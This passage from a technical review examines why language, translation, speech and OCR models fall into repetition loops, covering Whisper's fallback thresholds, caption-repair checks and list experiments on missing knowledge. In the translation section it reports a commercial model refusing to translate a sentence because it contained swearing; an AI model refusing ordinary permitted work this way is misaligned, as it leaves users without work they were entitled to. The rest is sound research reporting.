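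The researchers also tried to strengthen the model's translation behaviour by adding the typical output of the attention heads most involved in the task. This raised the loop rate in Chinese-to-English translation from 0.35% to about 2%. Disturbing the network was enough to cause more loops, as it was with the boosted neurons in open-ended text.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a Llama 2 model adapted for translation. The model translated 500,000 English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic similarity score flagged 0.127% of the translations as hallucinations, and a four-token repetition test classed about 80% of those as oscillatory. This share is much larger than in the earlier German–English system, but the two studies selected their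 failures differently.

The difficulty of the English sentences does not fully explain the failures. Of 384 sentences that produced hallucinations in Icelandic, only 16 also did so in Chinese. Some failures were associated with surface features, such as quotation marks in sentences translated into Chinese, Czech and Russian, or words in capitals in sentences translated into Czech and Russian. These features are weak evidence of whether the model knows the vocabulary.

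Tang and colleagues then sampled 40 new translations of each failed sentence from the same model and kept the one that a separate model rated closest in meaning to the source. On average, 99.6% of these replacements passed the hallucination test, though passing doesn't guarantee a good translation. Training the model to prefer the replacements over its failed translations cut the hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. A version that also trained on general translation preferences had 89% fewer hallucinations in French, Italian and Spanish, none of which were in the hallucination training pairs. Since examples in Czech or Chinese can hardly have taught the model French, they more likely changed how it generates text in general.

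Some recent tests find poor translations without loops. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) found no repeated tokens in the 50 worst translations from each of several language models. The paper links this to the low temperature of 0.1, but in open-ended text a low temperature makes loops more likely. A better explanation may be that the source sentence narrows down what should come next. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 slightly improved translation for nearly all the language pairs they tested.

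In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) still found occasional loops in commercial translation, including an Italian output that repeated "aspetta" ("wait") over and over. But many failures were fluent and much harder to spot. One Dutch translation attributed a nuclear programme to North Korea when the English sentence had named no country. Most of the severe failures they found in one public dataset were refusals or added explanations. One model declined to translate a sentence because it contained swearing, a reason unrelated to its ability to translate it.

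### Languages with little training data

Languages that are scarce in the training data offer a more direct test of the missing-knowledge explanation. Qian and Scherrer tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and found that most did markedly worse on pairs involving languages such as Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, but they did not report loop rates. The earlier *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) compared oscillatory and detached hallucinations across languages. A family of dedicated translation models had average hallucination rates above 10% for languages with little data. A smaller share of those hallucinations were oscillatory than in better-supported languages, and a larger share were detached.

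Loops may still have been more frequent per sentence in those languages, because hallucinations of all kinds were more common. But a monitor based on repetition would have caught a smaller share of the failures where the models knew least. ALMA-7B-R may show the same pattern, since repetition was least common among its Icelandic hallucinations (58%) and most common among its Chinese ones (86%).

Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AFRIDOC-MT*, report the clearest case of loops accompanying weak language ability. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, translate ten-sentence English passages into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu. Native speakers on the research team noticed that the model often repeated words and phrases in every language except Swahili. It also translated best into Swahili. On health texts, human raters gave these translations an average of 68 out of 100, compared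 with 16 for Hausa and less than 5 for each of the other languages. The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this pattern, although the researchers did not measure how often individual translations looped.

The same study describes repetition with a different cause. The researchers fine-tuned another model, LLaMAX3, on single sentences. Its Hausa translations scored 82 when it translated one sentence at a time but 46 when it received ten sentences at once, and native speakers noticed repetition in the longer outputs. A version fine-tuned on ten-sentence passages repeated itself less and scored 77. The first version's sentence-by-sentence score shows that it could translate into Hausa well, and Alabi and colleagues think it repeated itself because it had not learned to handle longer texts.

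## Transcribing speech and documents: repetition checks in deployed systems

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has a built-in repetition check. Whisper's encoder network converts up to 30 seconds of audio into internal representations, and its decoder network turns these into a transcript. The decoder works much like a language model, so it can get stuck in a loop. It can also write fluent sentences when nobody is speaking.

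Recordings without speech are a useful test of the missing-knowledge explanation. They contain nothing to transcribe, so any words in the output are wrong. If models repeat themselves when they lack information, they should often loop on these recordings.

### Whisper's fallback rule

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described the check in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). For each segment of audio, Whisper follows these steps:

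1. Transcribe the segment at temperature 0, with a beam search that keeps five candidate texts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability of the tokens and the compression ratio of the text.
3. If the average is below −1 or the ratio is above 2.4, transcribe the same audio again at a temperature 0.2 higher.
4. Stop when a transcript passes both tests, or after the attempt at temperature 1.0.

A segment can therefore go through six attempts. The average log-probability is the same confidence score that Guerreiro and colleagues used for translation. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token, so this test catches low-confidence transcripts. It is less suited to catching loops, because self-reinforcement makes repeated text more probable. If every token in a loop has a probability of 97%, the average is about −0.03, well above the limit, so the compression ratio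 is needed to catch the loop.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker read out "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers" and Whisper wrote "the 1st day of" over and over. The compression method behind gzip finds no repeated phrases in the correct sentence and adds a few bytes of its own, so the 55 characters become roughly 60 bytes, a ratio of about 0.9. Twenty copies of "the 1st day of" have 299 characters but compress to about 28 bytes, a ratio of about 11, because the method stores the phrase once and then an instruction to copy it. It takes at least five copies for the ratio to exceed 2.4.

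The ratio covers the whole segment, so a short loop can go undetected in a long transcript. If 600 characters of normal speech compress to 375 bytes, the ratio is 1.6. Five copies of the phrase at the end would add 75 characters and perhaps 20 bytes, which raises the ratio only to about 1.7.

Whisper has a separate rule for silence, which drops a segment if the model gives a high probability to a "no speech" token and the average log-probability is low. This rule and the fallback both depend on the software that runs the model, because neither is part of the trained network. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that vLLM, which many companies use to serve models, offers none of Whisper's thresholds.

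### Recordings that contain no speech

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of Whisper on such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They collected 301,317 sound files, including animal noises, machinery, weather, white noise and silence, and removed anything labelled as containing a human voice or music. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of them (40.3%). Only 11,049 of those outputs (9.1%) contained a loop.

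Most of the other outputs were short stock phrases. After the researchers reduced each loop to a single copy, "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of all hallucinations. Such phrases probably come from the video subtitles in Whisper's training data. They are too short to have a high compression ratio, and a viewer could easily mistake them for real speech.

These figures describe what Whisper writes on its first attempt, because Barański and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0, which prevented further attempts. They don't measure how much the fallback rule misses. In normal use, the confidence test might also reject some of the stock phrases.

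Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tested the rule for silence on 26,963 clips without speech. The rule misclassified 72.6% of them as speech with Whisper small and 86.9% with large-v3. They explain that the model often produces invented text with high confidence and gives the "no speech" token a low probability, so the rule's two conditions both fail. They did not test the compression ratio.

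Barański and colleagues also cut or extended 200 recordings without speech to different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the files at one second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Of those outputs, 0.7% looped at one second and 9.6% at 30 seconds. The same recording often produced different text at different lengths. Since there was no speech to recognise at any length, the differences came from how the model handles its input.

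In another experiment, they took 80 clips of speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds before or after the speech. With 20 seconds of added sound that did not overlap the speech, their detector flagged 27.8% of the files, and about 80% of the flagged files contained loops. The 80% figure is inflated because the detector could recognise only loops and phrases from a list of known hallucinations. Still, about 22% of all the files contained a loop, even though Whisper could transcribe the speech in them. Loops are therefore a poor sign that the model cannot transcribe what a speaker said.

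Removing loops is still worthwhile. Transcription researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Inserted words can push it above 100%. On another set of clips with added sounds, Whisper's rate was 104.8%. Deleting loops and listed phrases from the transcripts reduced it to 17.1%. Using a separate program to remove sections without speech before transcription instead reduced it to 8.0%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%.

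### Hallucinations in ordinary speech

Loops are an even smaller part of the problem in ordinary speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts from company earnings calls that people had already checked for hallucinations. They had marked 858 transcripts as containing hallucinations but only 18 as containing loops, equivalent to about 2% of the hallucinated transcripts.

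The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect hallucinations from the three values that Whisper calculates: average log-probability, compression ratio and the probability of no speech. They scored it by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain hallucinations, and recall is the detection rate. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

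and the score is high only if both are high. The classifier's F1 was 23.6%. For comparison, flagging all 3,611 transcripts would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 24%, for an F1 of about 38%. The three values may still help Whisper decide when to try again, but they hardly distinguish invented text from other results of poor audio.

A direct measure of repetition did no better. Jasiński and colleagues counted repeated five-word sequences and calculated how often a transcript with a hallucination would have more of them than one without. This figure, the AUC, was 50.3%, and guessing would achieve 50%. The number of characters per second of audio was more useful, with an AUC of 68.2%, because transcripts with hallucinations often contain too much text for a short recording.

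The model's internal activity contained much more information about errors. A network that used the activity of Whisper's decoder during transcription, without access to the correct text, detected errors with an F1 of 62.1% on held-out transcripts. The best classifier that used only features of the output, such as repetition and speed, reached 37.7%. So the decoder's activity often contains signs of an error, but those signs seldom appear as a loop in the transcript.

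### The same damaged audio in different models

A recogniser's design also strongly affects how often it loops. Ginjala and colleagues compared nine models on about 26,000 recordings of people reading set sentences. In one test, they silenced 30% of each recording in scattered chunks, so every model lost the same information. They then classified the inserted words, meaning words in the transcript that had no counterpart in the correct text.

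| Model | Word error rate | Inserted words | Share of inserted words in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 58.9% | Not reported | Under 2% |
| Whisper-small | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% |

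Wav2Vec2 and Whisper-small made about the same number of errors overall, but almost none of Wav2Vec2's inserted words were in loops. Wav2Vec2 converts short slices of audio directly into characters and has no decoder that reads its own earlier output. Without that feedback, repetition can't reinforce itself, and the model produces misspelled fragments instead. A repetition check designed for Whisper would be almost useless for Wav2Vec2, even when its transcripts were badly wrong.

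The decoder alone doesn't explain the results, though. The Qwen3, Canary and Granite models all pass audio to a pretrained language model, yet their shares range from 3% to 57%. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to how much each model compresses the audio before the language model receives it. Qwen3 compresses it little, Canary more, and Granite a great deal. This partly fits the missing-knowledge explanation, since a decoder with less detail about the sound has less to base its next word on. But the models also differ in their training data and language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

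The table's last column describes words, not recordings, so a few recordings with hundreds of repeats could account for most of a model's total. Zolkepli reports that one Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. The rate fell to 33.9% after excluding the roughly 1% of clips in which the model repeated a token six or more times in a row.

Better recognition does not always mean fewer loops either. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English with no added damage, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-small replaced 12.9% of words with wrong ones, while the larger Whisper-large-v3 replaced 8.3%. But the larger model's rate of inserted words was 9.6%, three times the smaller model's 3.2%, and 43% of its insertions were in loops. Inserting silence equal to 75% of each recording's length lowered large-v3's overall error rate for these speakers from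 19.2% to 14.5%. The silence added no information about the words, so an inability to understand the accent cannot have caused all of the errors.

Zolkepli found a similar contrast between Whisper large-v3 and a faster version called turbo, which has 4 decoder layers instead of 32. He tested both on short clips in 58 languages. They were almost equally accurate in a typical language, with character error rates of 7.5% and 7.8%, but turbo looped on 4.7% of clips and large-v3 on 0.9%. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips on which large-v3 had looped. If the audio were the main cause, the models should have looped on more of the same clips.

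### What happens inside Whisper during a loop

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 that sustain loops. They collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to make the model loop. They then reran these recordings, each time replacing one component's activity with its activity on a clean recording that did not cause repetition. If the loop disappeared, that component had helped to cause it.

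Only the cross-attention layers, through which the decoder reads the encoder's representation of the audio, had a measurable effect. Replacing their activity in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops. Intervening on just head 13 in layer 18, one of the model's 640 cross-attention heads, suppressed 78.1%. This doesn't establish that the head controls repetition, because the change in layer 23 worked almost as well without altering it. Between them, the two interventions stopped 89%.

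Self-attention layers, which the decoder uses to read its earlier text, had no measurable effect. This is surprising because the induction heads that copy repeated text in ordinary language models are self-attention heads. Whisper's loops may depend more on how the decoder reads the audio. For example, it may keep returning to the same part of the recording, but Glazer and colleagues did not test this.

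In another experiment, they skipped the last layers of the encoder and gave the decoder partly processed audio. When they stopped the encoder at any layer up to about 22 of 32, the output was mostly blank or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent but false sentence. In one recording, the speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and then described a difficult day, but the output was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Loops began at layer 27 and were most common at layer 30, where they affected about 60% of recordings. The last two layers restored normal transcripts.

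In this test, Whisper's decoder produced no text, invented text or loops from the same speech, depending on how far the encoder had processed it. Loops were most common when the representation was nearly complete, not when most of the information was missing. However, the decoder was not trained on unfinished representations, so it may fail differently when a recording is unclear.

### Repetition that people really say

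A correct transcript repeats whatever the speaker repeated, so any check that looks only at the text will give false alarms. In the compression example above, someone who said "the 1st day of" five times would trigger Whisper's fallback. The correct transcript would fail the check at every temperature, so Whisper would either accept a wrong transcript that passed or keep its final attempt, made at temperature 1.0, where its output is most random.

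Real repetition in speech can also start a loop. Glazer and colleagues report that a speaker who says "hey" ten times can make Whisper write it hundreds of times. A check would correctly flag that transcript, but the model would have recognised the word correctly and only repeated it too many times.

Zolkepli built a test for this from 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. He used greedy decoding with no fallback and divided the number of repeats in each transcript by the number in the audio. For large-v3, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00, so at least 95% of transcripts had no extra repeats. For turbo it was 18.3, so about one transcript in twenty had at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio. Two versions of Whisper that another group had fine-tuned for Malay reached 55.0 and 73.3.

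One of the Malay models made the opposite error and omitted real speech. It had learned to stay silent from large amounts of audio without speech, and it wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it also left out the speech entirely in 58% of the clips with real repetition. A test that counted only runaway loops would score these omissions as successes.

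Zolkepli tested models, not a detector, so the test doesn't give a false positive rate for repetition checks. It does show that a check needs some information about the audio. The translation detector that Guerreiro and colleagues used could count repeats in the source text, but a speech recogniser has no source text. It could instead compare the length of the transcript with the length of the recording. For example, a transcript that repeats "hey" 300 times for a five-second recording has more words than anyone could say in that time.

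### Repairing television captions

In *CAST*, Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026) describe a repetition check that Warner Bros. Discovery uses when captioning television programmes. The system transcribes each segment with Whisper large-v3 at temperature 0, then checks the transcript for any phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row, or any single character that occurs at least five times in a row. The limit of six is meant to keep the check from flagging a speaker who says "no no no".

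Longer runs must also contain at least eight occurrences of the phrase, begin after the first fifth of the transcript, or make up at least 70% of its words. A run of exactly six occurrences can also qualify if it begins after the first 60% of the transcript. Unlike the compression ratio, these rules can detect a short loop at the end of a long passage.

When the check flags a segment, the system transcribes the audio again instead of deleting text. It first retries the whole segment with Whisper's rising temperatures. If the result still loops, the system estimates where the loop began, splits the audio there and transcribes each half separately. It then tries other split points, working backwards from the end one second at a time, until both halves pass the check. If only the last second still loops, it keeps the text before that. If every attempt fails, it keeps the original transcript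 so that the repair can't remove genuine words.

Mishra and colleagues recorded the check's results on 100 programmes totalling about 60 hours. It flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or 0.6%. A single retry produced a transcript that passed for 37 of the 55. The system searched for a split point in the other 18 and kept the original text for 3 of them. The search can be slow; one 95-second segment needed 29 attempts.

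The same model therefore escaped about two-thirds of its loops when it retried the same audio once. As in translation, this suggests that many loops come from unlucky word choices during generation rather than an inability to process the input. But a transcript passes if the detector no longer finds repetition, so the replacement could still be wrong. Nobody labelled the segments by hand, so the detection rate and false positive rate are unknown.

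Songs can cause false alarms. The system sends segments with lyrics to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to keep any repetition the singer performs. But the resulting text still goes through the same check, so a chorus that repeats a line eight times could trigger a repair.

The complete system had a word error rate of 5.36%, compared with 6.99% for the company's previous software. Mishra and colleagues did not test it with the repetition check switched off. Since the check affected only 0.6% of segments, other changes, such as better detection of quiet speech, may account for most of the improvement.

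### Reading documents

Models that read scanned pages have a similar task. An image encoder processes the page and a language model writes out the text, so the output should follow the page closely. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, measured loops in more than a dozen such models, including two from their own company. Their test contains 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including printed, handwritten and legal documents. They count a loop only if the output repeats itself and reaches the length limit, so they leave out loops that end sooner.

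DeepSeek-OCR looped on 22.0% of pages and GLM-OCR on 11.7%, although both are designed to read documents. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, looped on 5.7%. Of the company's own models, DharmaOCR Full looped on 0.4% (two pages) and DharmaOCR Lite on 0.2% (one page).

The test also gave each model an accuracy score from 0 to 1, based on how closely its text matched the correct transcript. The least accurate models often looped the most, partly because looping itself lowers the score. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 0.549 and looped on 0.6% of pages, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.829 and looped nine times as often. A repetition check would have missed most of the pages that Qwen2.5-VL-3B read badly.

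Cardoso and colleagues trained several models in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to reproduce correct transcripts of nearly 40,000 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. The second, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of transcripts of the same page. It trained the model to raise the probability of the better transcript relative to the worse one, without moving too far from the first-stage model. The researchers used transcripts with loops as the worse examples wherever they could. The table gives the accuracy score and the share of pages with loops at each stage.

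| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 0.791, 2.62% | 0.917, 1.61% | 0.921, 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.839, 2.42% | 0.904, 1.61% | 0.906, 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.549, 0.60% | 0.819, 3.23% | 0.793, 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.214, 33.96% | 0.640, 16.13% | 0.654, 4.03% |

If loops came mainly from missing ability, fine-tuning should have reduced them as the models learned to read the documents. It did so for three of the four models. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on 16 pages after fine-tuning, up from 3, even though it became much more accurate. One possible reason is that it wrote less text before fine-tuning, giving it fewer chances to loop, though Cardoso and colleagues did not test this. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights raised Gemma's score from 0.214 to 0.354, but also raised its loop rate from 34% to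 52%.

Preference training reduced loops in all four models but changed their accuracy only slightly, which is evidence that a model's tendency to loop is partly separate from its ability to read a page. With Gemma, about 60 of the 496 pages stopped looping, yet the average score rose by only 0.014. If those pages had gone from a score near zero to the model's average, the overall score would have risen by about 0.08. Some of them may already have scored well for the text before the loop, and other pages may have become worse. Many of the 60 pages may also have still contained serious errors, which a repetition check could no longer detect.

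Loops waste time even when a system catches them, because the model keeps writing until it reaches its limit. Cardoso and colleagues processed three collections of documents with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, handling up to 30 pages at once. They estimated that the collections would have taken 10%, 4% and 42% less time if each looping page had needed only the average time. In the third collection, the model spent almost three minutes on loops after it had finished every normal page.

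Loops may slow down other pages too, since long outputs take up memory that all pages share. While a loop was running, normal pages took 15% to 71% longer on average, depending on the collection. Some of that difference could have come from denser pages that happened to run at the same time. For a company that processes millions of pages, these delays can justify a repetition check even if it does little to identify other pages the model has misread.

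## Lists and biographies: the experiments that tied repetition to missing facts

Translation and transcription systems receive the information they need as input, but a language model asked to list the planets has to rely on what it learned in training. A researcher can therefore ask it for more facts than it could have. Ivgi and colleagues did this, and their results are the most direct evidence that models repeat themselves when they run out of facts.

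The experiments used open models available in 2024, from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding.

### Lists with more slots than answers

The main dataset, TriviaFacts, has 95 questions with short, well-known answers. Each prompt asks for 25 items, although fewer exist. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." on a new line. There are five colours, so 20 of the 25 slots have no correct answer. The paper gives the maximum number of answers to a question as 15 in one place and 10 in another, so every prompt has at least ten slots with no correct answer.

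Three other datasets vary the task. Qampari contains 100 list questions based on Wikipedia. FakeQampari replaces the subjects of these questions with invented names, for example asking for 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". The third dataset asks for biographies of 125 people, 25 at each of five levels of fame, measured by how often they appear in Wikipedia.

In the lists, the first mention of an item counts as correct or hallucinated, and every later mention counts as a repetition. A program applied these labels, allowing for small differences in wording. Ivgi and colleagues found that it was right in more than 95% of the cases they checked by hand. The table shows one model's answer to a request for 25 planets in our solar system.

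| Slots | What the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune | Correct |
| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | Hallucinated |
| 14–25 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Pallas, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas | Repeated |

The last twelve items form an irregular soft loop. All the repeated names are bodies in the asteroid belt, and the model never repeated any of the eight planets. It seems to have copied recent items rather than those most likely to be right. After slot 25, it kept writing out the same prompt and list. Ivgi and colleagues counted only the first 25 items, so their figures leave out this larger loop.

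The example also shows that a model can run out of answers without lacking knowledge. The model listed all eight planets, so it had every fact the question required. Its mistake was to continue the list, as the prompt instructed. A monitor should reject slots 14 to 25 without concluding that the model lacks knowledge of the planets.

The invented names are a better test of ignorance, because a model can't know anything about a made-up person like Haru Tanemura and should say so. Biographies of obscure people are better still, because the facts exist but the model may not have learned them.

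### The order within a list

As in the planets example, the lists that Pythia-12B wrote for TriviaFacts almost always gave correct answers first, then hallucinations, then repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues report the same order for the other models and datasets. In one exception, a list of halogens began with caesium and neon, which are not halogens, before it reached fluorine. In another, a model named five phases of sleep and then cycled through them up to slot 25 without inventing any.

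To test the order statistically, Ivgi and colleagues gave each correct item a 3, each hallucination a 2 and each repetition a 1. They then calculated a ShiftScore for each list, which the paper prints as

ShiftScore = (1/(n−1)) Σ 1[fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ]

where n is the number of items and fᵢ is the number given to the ith item. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The score is thus the share of neighbouring pairs in which the number rises or stays the same. But the predicted order runs from 3 down to 1, so the sign should be ≤. The printed version gives its highest score to lists that run in the opposite direction. It is probably a misprint.

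The planets list has 24 neighbouring pairs, and the label changes in only two of them. The next table shows the score each version of the formula would give the same 25 labels in different orders.

| Order of the labels | As printed (≥) | Corrected (≤) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, hallucinated, repeated | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hallucinated, correct, repeated | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Repeated, hallucinated, correct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
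| Average of all random orders | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ivgi and colleagues compared the scores of real lists with the average scores of 1,000 random shuffles. They used a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. The real lists scored higher for all 14 models analyzed, both on TriviaFacts, with and without sampling, and on Qampari. Every p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

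However, the test mainly shows that items with the same label are grouped together in the list. Any order that keeps them together scores above 0.9 in this example, compared with 0.67 for a shuffled list. A model that hallucinated first and gave correct answers afterwards would also pass. The researchers' plots of individual lists are better evidence of which comes first.

The labelling also guarantees part of the order, because an item only counts as a repetition if it has appeared before. Repetitions therefore tend to come late whatever causes them. If a program picks names at random from a set of 13, with no information about which are true, the chance that it repeats an earlier name is 8% in the second slot and 85% in the 25th.

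The finding that correct answers come before hallucinations is more informative, because the labelling doesn't force that order. It suggests that models first write the facts they have learned best, then less reliable ones. It doesn't establish why they start repeating. They may have run out of plausible names, or the growing list may have given them more to copy.

### Repetition in biographies

Because biographies have no numbered items to label, Ivgi and colleagues used an automatic tool to split each one into single statements, which ChatGPT 3.5 then checked against Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with mostly correct statements about her films. It then made false claims about her parents and brothers, repeated her film credits in different words, and finally repeated earlier statements exactly.

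The labels for this biography are less reliable than those for the lists. The statement "The Orphanage is a film" was labeled correct the first time it appeared and a hallucination the second time. Several film credits that only reworded earlier ones were counted as new correct facts.

Ivgi and colleagues therefore also used a DiversityScore, the share of tokens that are distinct. If each word is a token, "She acted in Madrid. She acted in Rome." has eight tokens, five of them distinct, so it scores 0.63. Repeating both sentences once lowers the score to 0.31.

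Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The paper says they almost never exceed 0.6, which is presumably an error for "almost never fall below 0.6". The weaker models' scores dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Llama 3 8B also became more repetitive than the human text, but more slowly.

It is unclear how much of this decline reflects missing knowledge. The paper's main text describes the people in this comparison as frequently mentioned, so models should be least uncertain about them, but the plot's caption describes them as rare. If the main text is correct, the models became repetitive even when writing about relatively familiar people, which would suggest an effect of length.

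A researcher could use the five levels of fame to test more directly whether the same model repeats itself more in biographies of obscure people than in equally long biographies of famous ones. Ivgi and colleagues instead mainly compare different models at each level. For the most obscure people, larger Pythia models wrote more statements in total and more false ones.

### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

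The balance between repetition and hallucination also varied with model size and training length. On TriviaFacts, small Pythia models mostly repeated items. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, but did so less as training continued.

Instruction tuning also generally led to fewer repetitions and more hallucinations. Llama 3 70B was an exception because the tuned version often ended its list early or changed the subject, and so produced fewer items of every kind.

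This shift is partly arithmetic, because in a list of 25 items each additional correct or invented answer leaves less room for repetition. FakeQampari avoids some of this difficulty, since no answer about an invented person can be correct. Every model gave some false answers, and the proportion of hallucinated answers on FakeQampari rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to more than 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. That is about eight invented titles in a full list, up from about four.

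Ivgi and colleagues also ran TriviaFacts without asking for a set number of items. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, the average number of repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the average number of hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Repetitions fell from 85% to 61% of the two combined. If this pattern holds, repetition becomes a weaker warning of missing knowledge as models improve.

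A monitor could still flag many of the larger models' lists as a whole, since they contained almost ten repetitions on average. But it would not identify which of the non-repeated items were false. It might also react late, as in the planets example, where the first repetition comes after five wrong answers.

These figures don't give a detection rate, because an average per list doesn't show how many lists contained any repetition. They don't give a false positive rate either, because every TriviaFacts prompt that asks for 25 items has fewer than 25 correct answers, so no model could have completed the list correctly. A useful control would ask for 25 of the 50 American states and check how often models that can name them still repeat some.

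### The same questions at higher temperatures

Ivgi and colleagues next changed the decoding while keeping the model and questions the same. They had Pythia-12B answer each TriviaFacts question five times at each of several temperatures. At higher temperatures, it repeated fewer items, hallucinated more, and gave fewer correct answers. One reason they suggest for the drop in correct answers is that if the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding will always choose it, but sampling at temperature 1 will miss it almost half the time. Raising the threshold in top-p sampling had a similar effect to raising the temperature.

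The number of repetitions changed while the model's knowledge did not, so supporters of the artifact explanation can make the same argument here as about GPT-2's loops in ordinary prose.

Supporters of the knowledge explanation can point out that sampling removed the repetitions on TriviaFacts without fixing the underlying problem. The model filled more slots with false answers and gave fewer correct ones. In contrast, translation and captioning systems often produced an acceptable output when they tried again, which suggested that they had been able to do the task all along.

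Both arguments are sound, but the second is weaker than it looks because at least ten slots on every list have no correct answer. Any new item there must be false, so fewer repetitions will mean more hallucinations unless the model stops writing or fills other slots correctly. A more informative test would be to remove the repetitions from lists that still have correct answers left, as Lazaridis and colleagues did with Gemma 4 in 2026.

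Sampling can also change what a model repeats without stopping the repetition. Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling to rerun prompts that had made Pythia-1.4B loop under greedy decoding. With p below 0.5, nearly all the outputs still contained repetition, but the repeated text was often quite different.

### What else could explain the repetition

Ivgi and colleagues argue that their questions are simple enough that any incorrect answer results from uncertainty. But Mahaut and Franzon found that Pythia models under greedy decoding also loop after most ordinary sentence openings. Some of the repetition in the lists may come from the same tendency.

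That tendency probably doesn't explain the whole difference between small and large models. The loop rate on ordinary sentences was almost the same at 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but repetition in lists fell considerably from the smaller Pythia models to the larger ones. Greater knowledge could explain the difference, although the two studies measured repetition differently.

Ivgi and colleagues did not test repetition penalties, which many deployed systems use. A penalty would probably replace some repetitions with hallucinations, much as a higher temperature did, but their results can't show how many.

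Models may also repeat themselves because the prompt asks for 25 items. Removing the number from the prompt only partly tests this, because base models are trained on text of a fixed length and rarely end their output on their own. Even without a requested length, the smaller Pythia models produced about 19 hallucinated or repeated items per list, and the larger ones produced about 16.

The researchers also tried to show base models how to stop by starting each prompt with three short, complete lists, each followed by a list on a new topic. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often copied this pattern and changed topic, in some cases leaving an average of as many as 20 of the 25 slots unused. The examples didn't teach them any of the missing answers, so whether a model fills its list with repetitions depends partly on whether it has learned to stop.

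Pythia and OLMo models learned less from the examples and still averaged more than seven hallucinations per list. Pythia-410M almost always wrote about five items and then repeated the whole list indefinitely. The analysis counted this repetition as a change of topic, so the model appeared to do much better than the others, and some of the clearest loops in the study were recorded as successful stopping.

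Nearly all the instruction-tuned models hallucinated more when they were told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more.

According to Ivgi and colleagues' code repository, the released data files contain the five most probable tokens at each step and their probabilities. These could show whether a model gave one token a high probability when it first repeated an item, or gave several tokens low probabilities. The paper does not report this comparison.

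### Separating missing facts from length

As a list gets longer, the model has fewer facts left to add and more text to copy. None of the experiments by Ivgi and colleagues separates these two effects. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates them for factual errors, but not for repetition.

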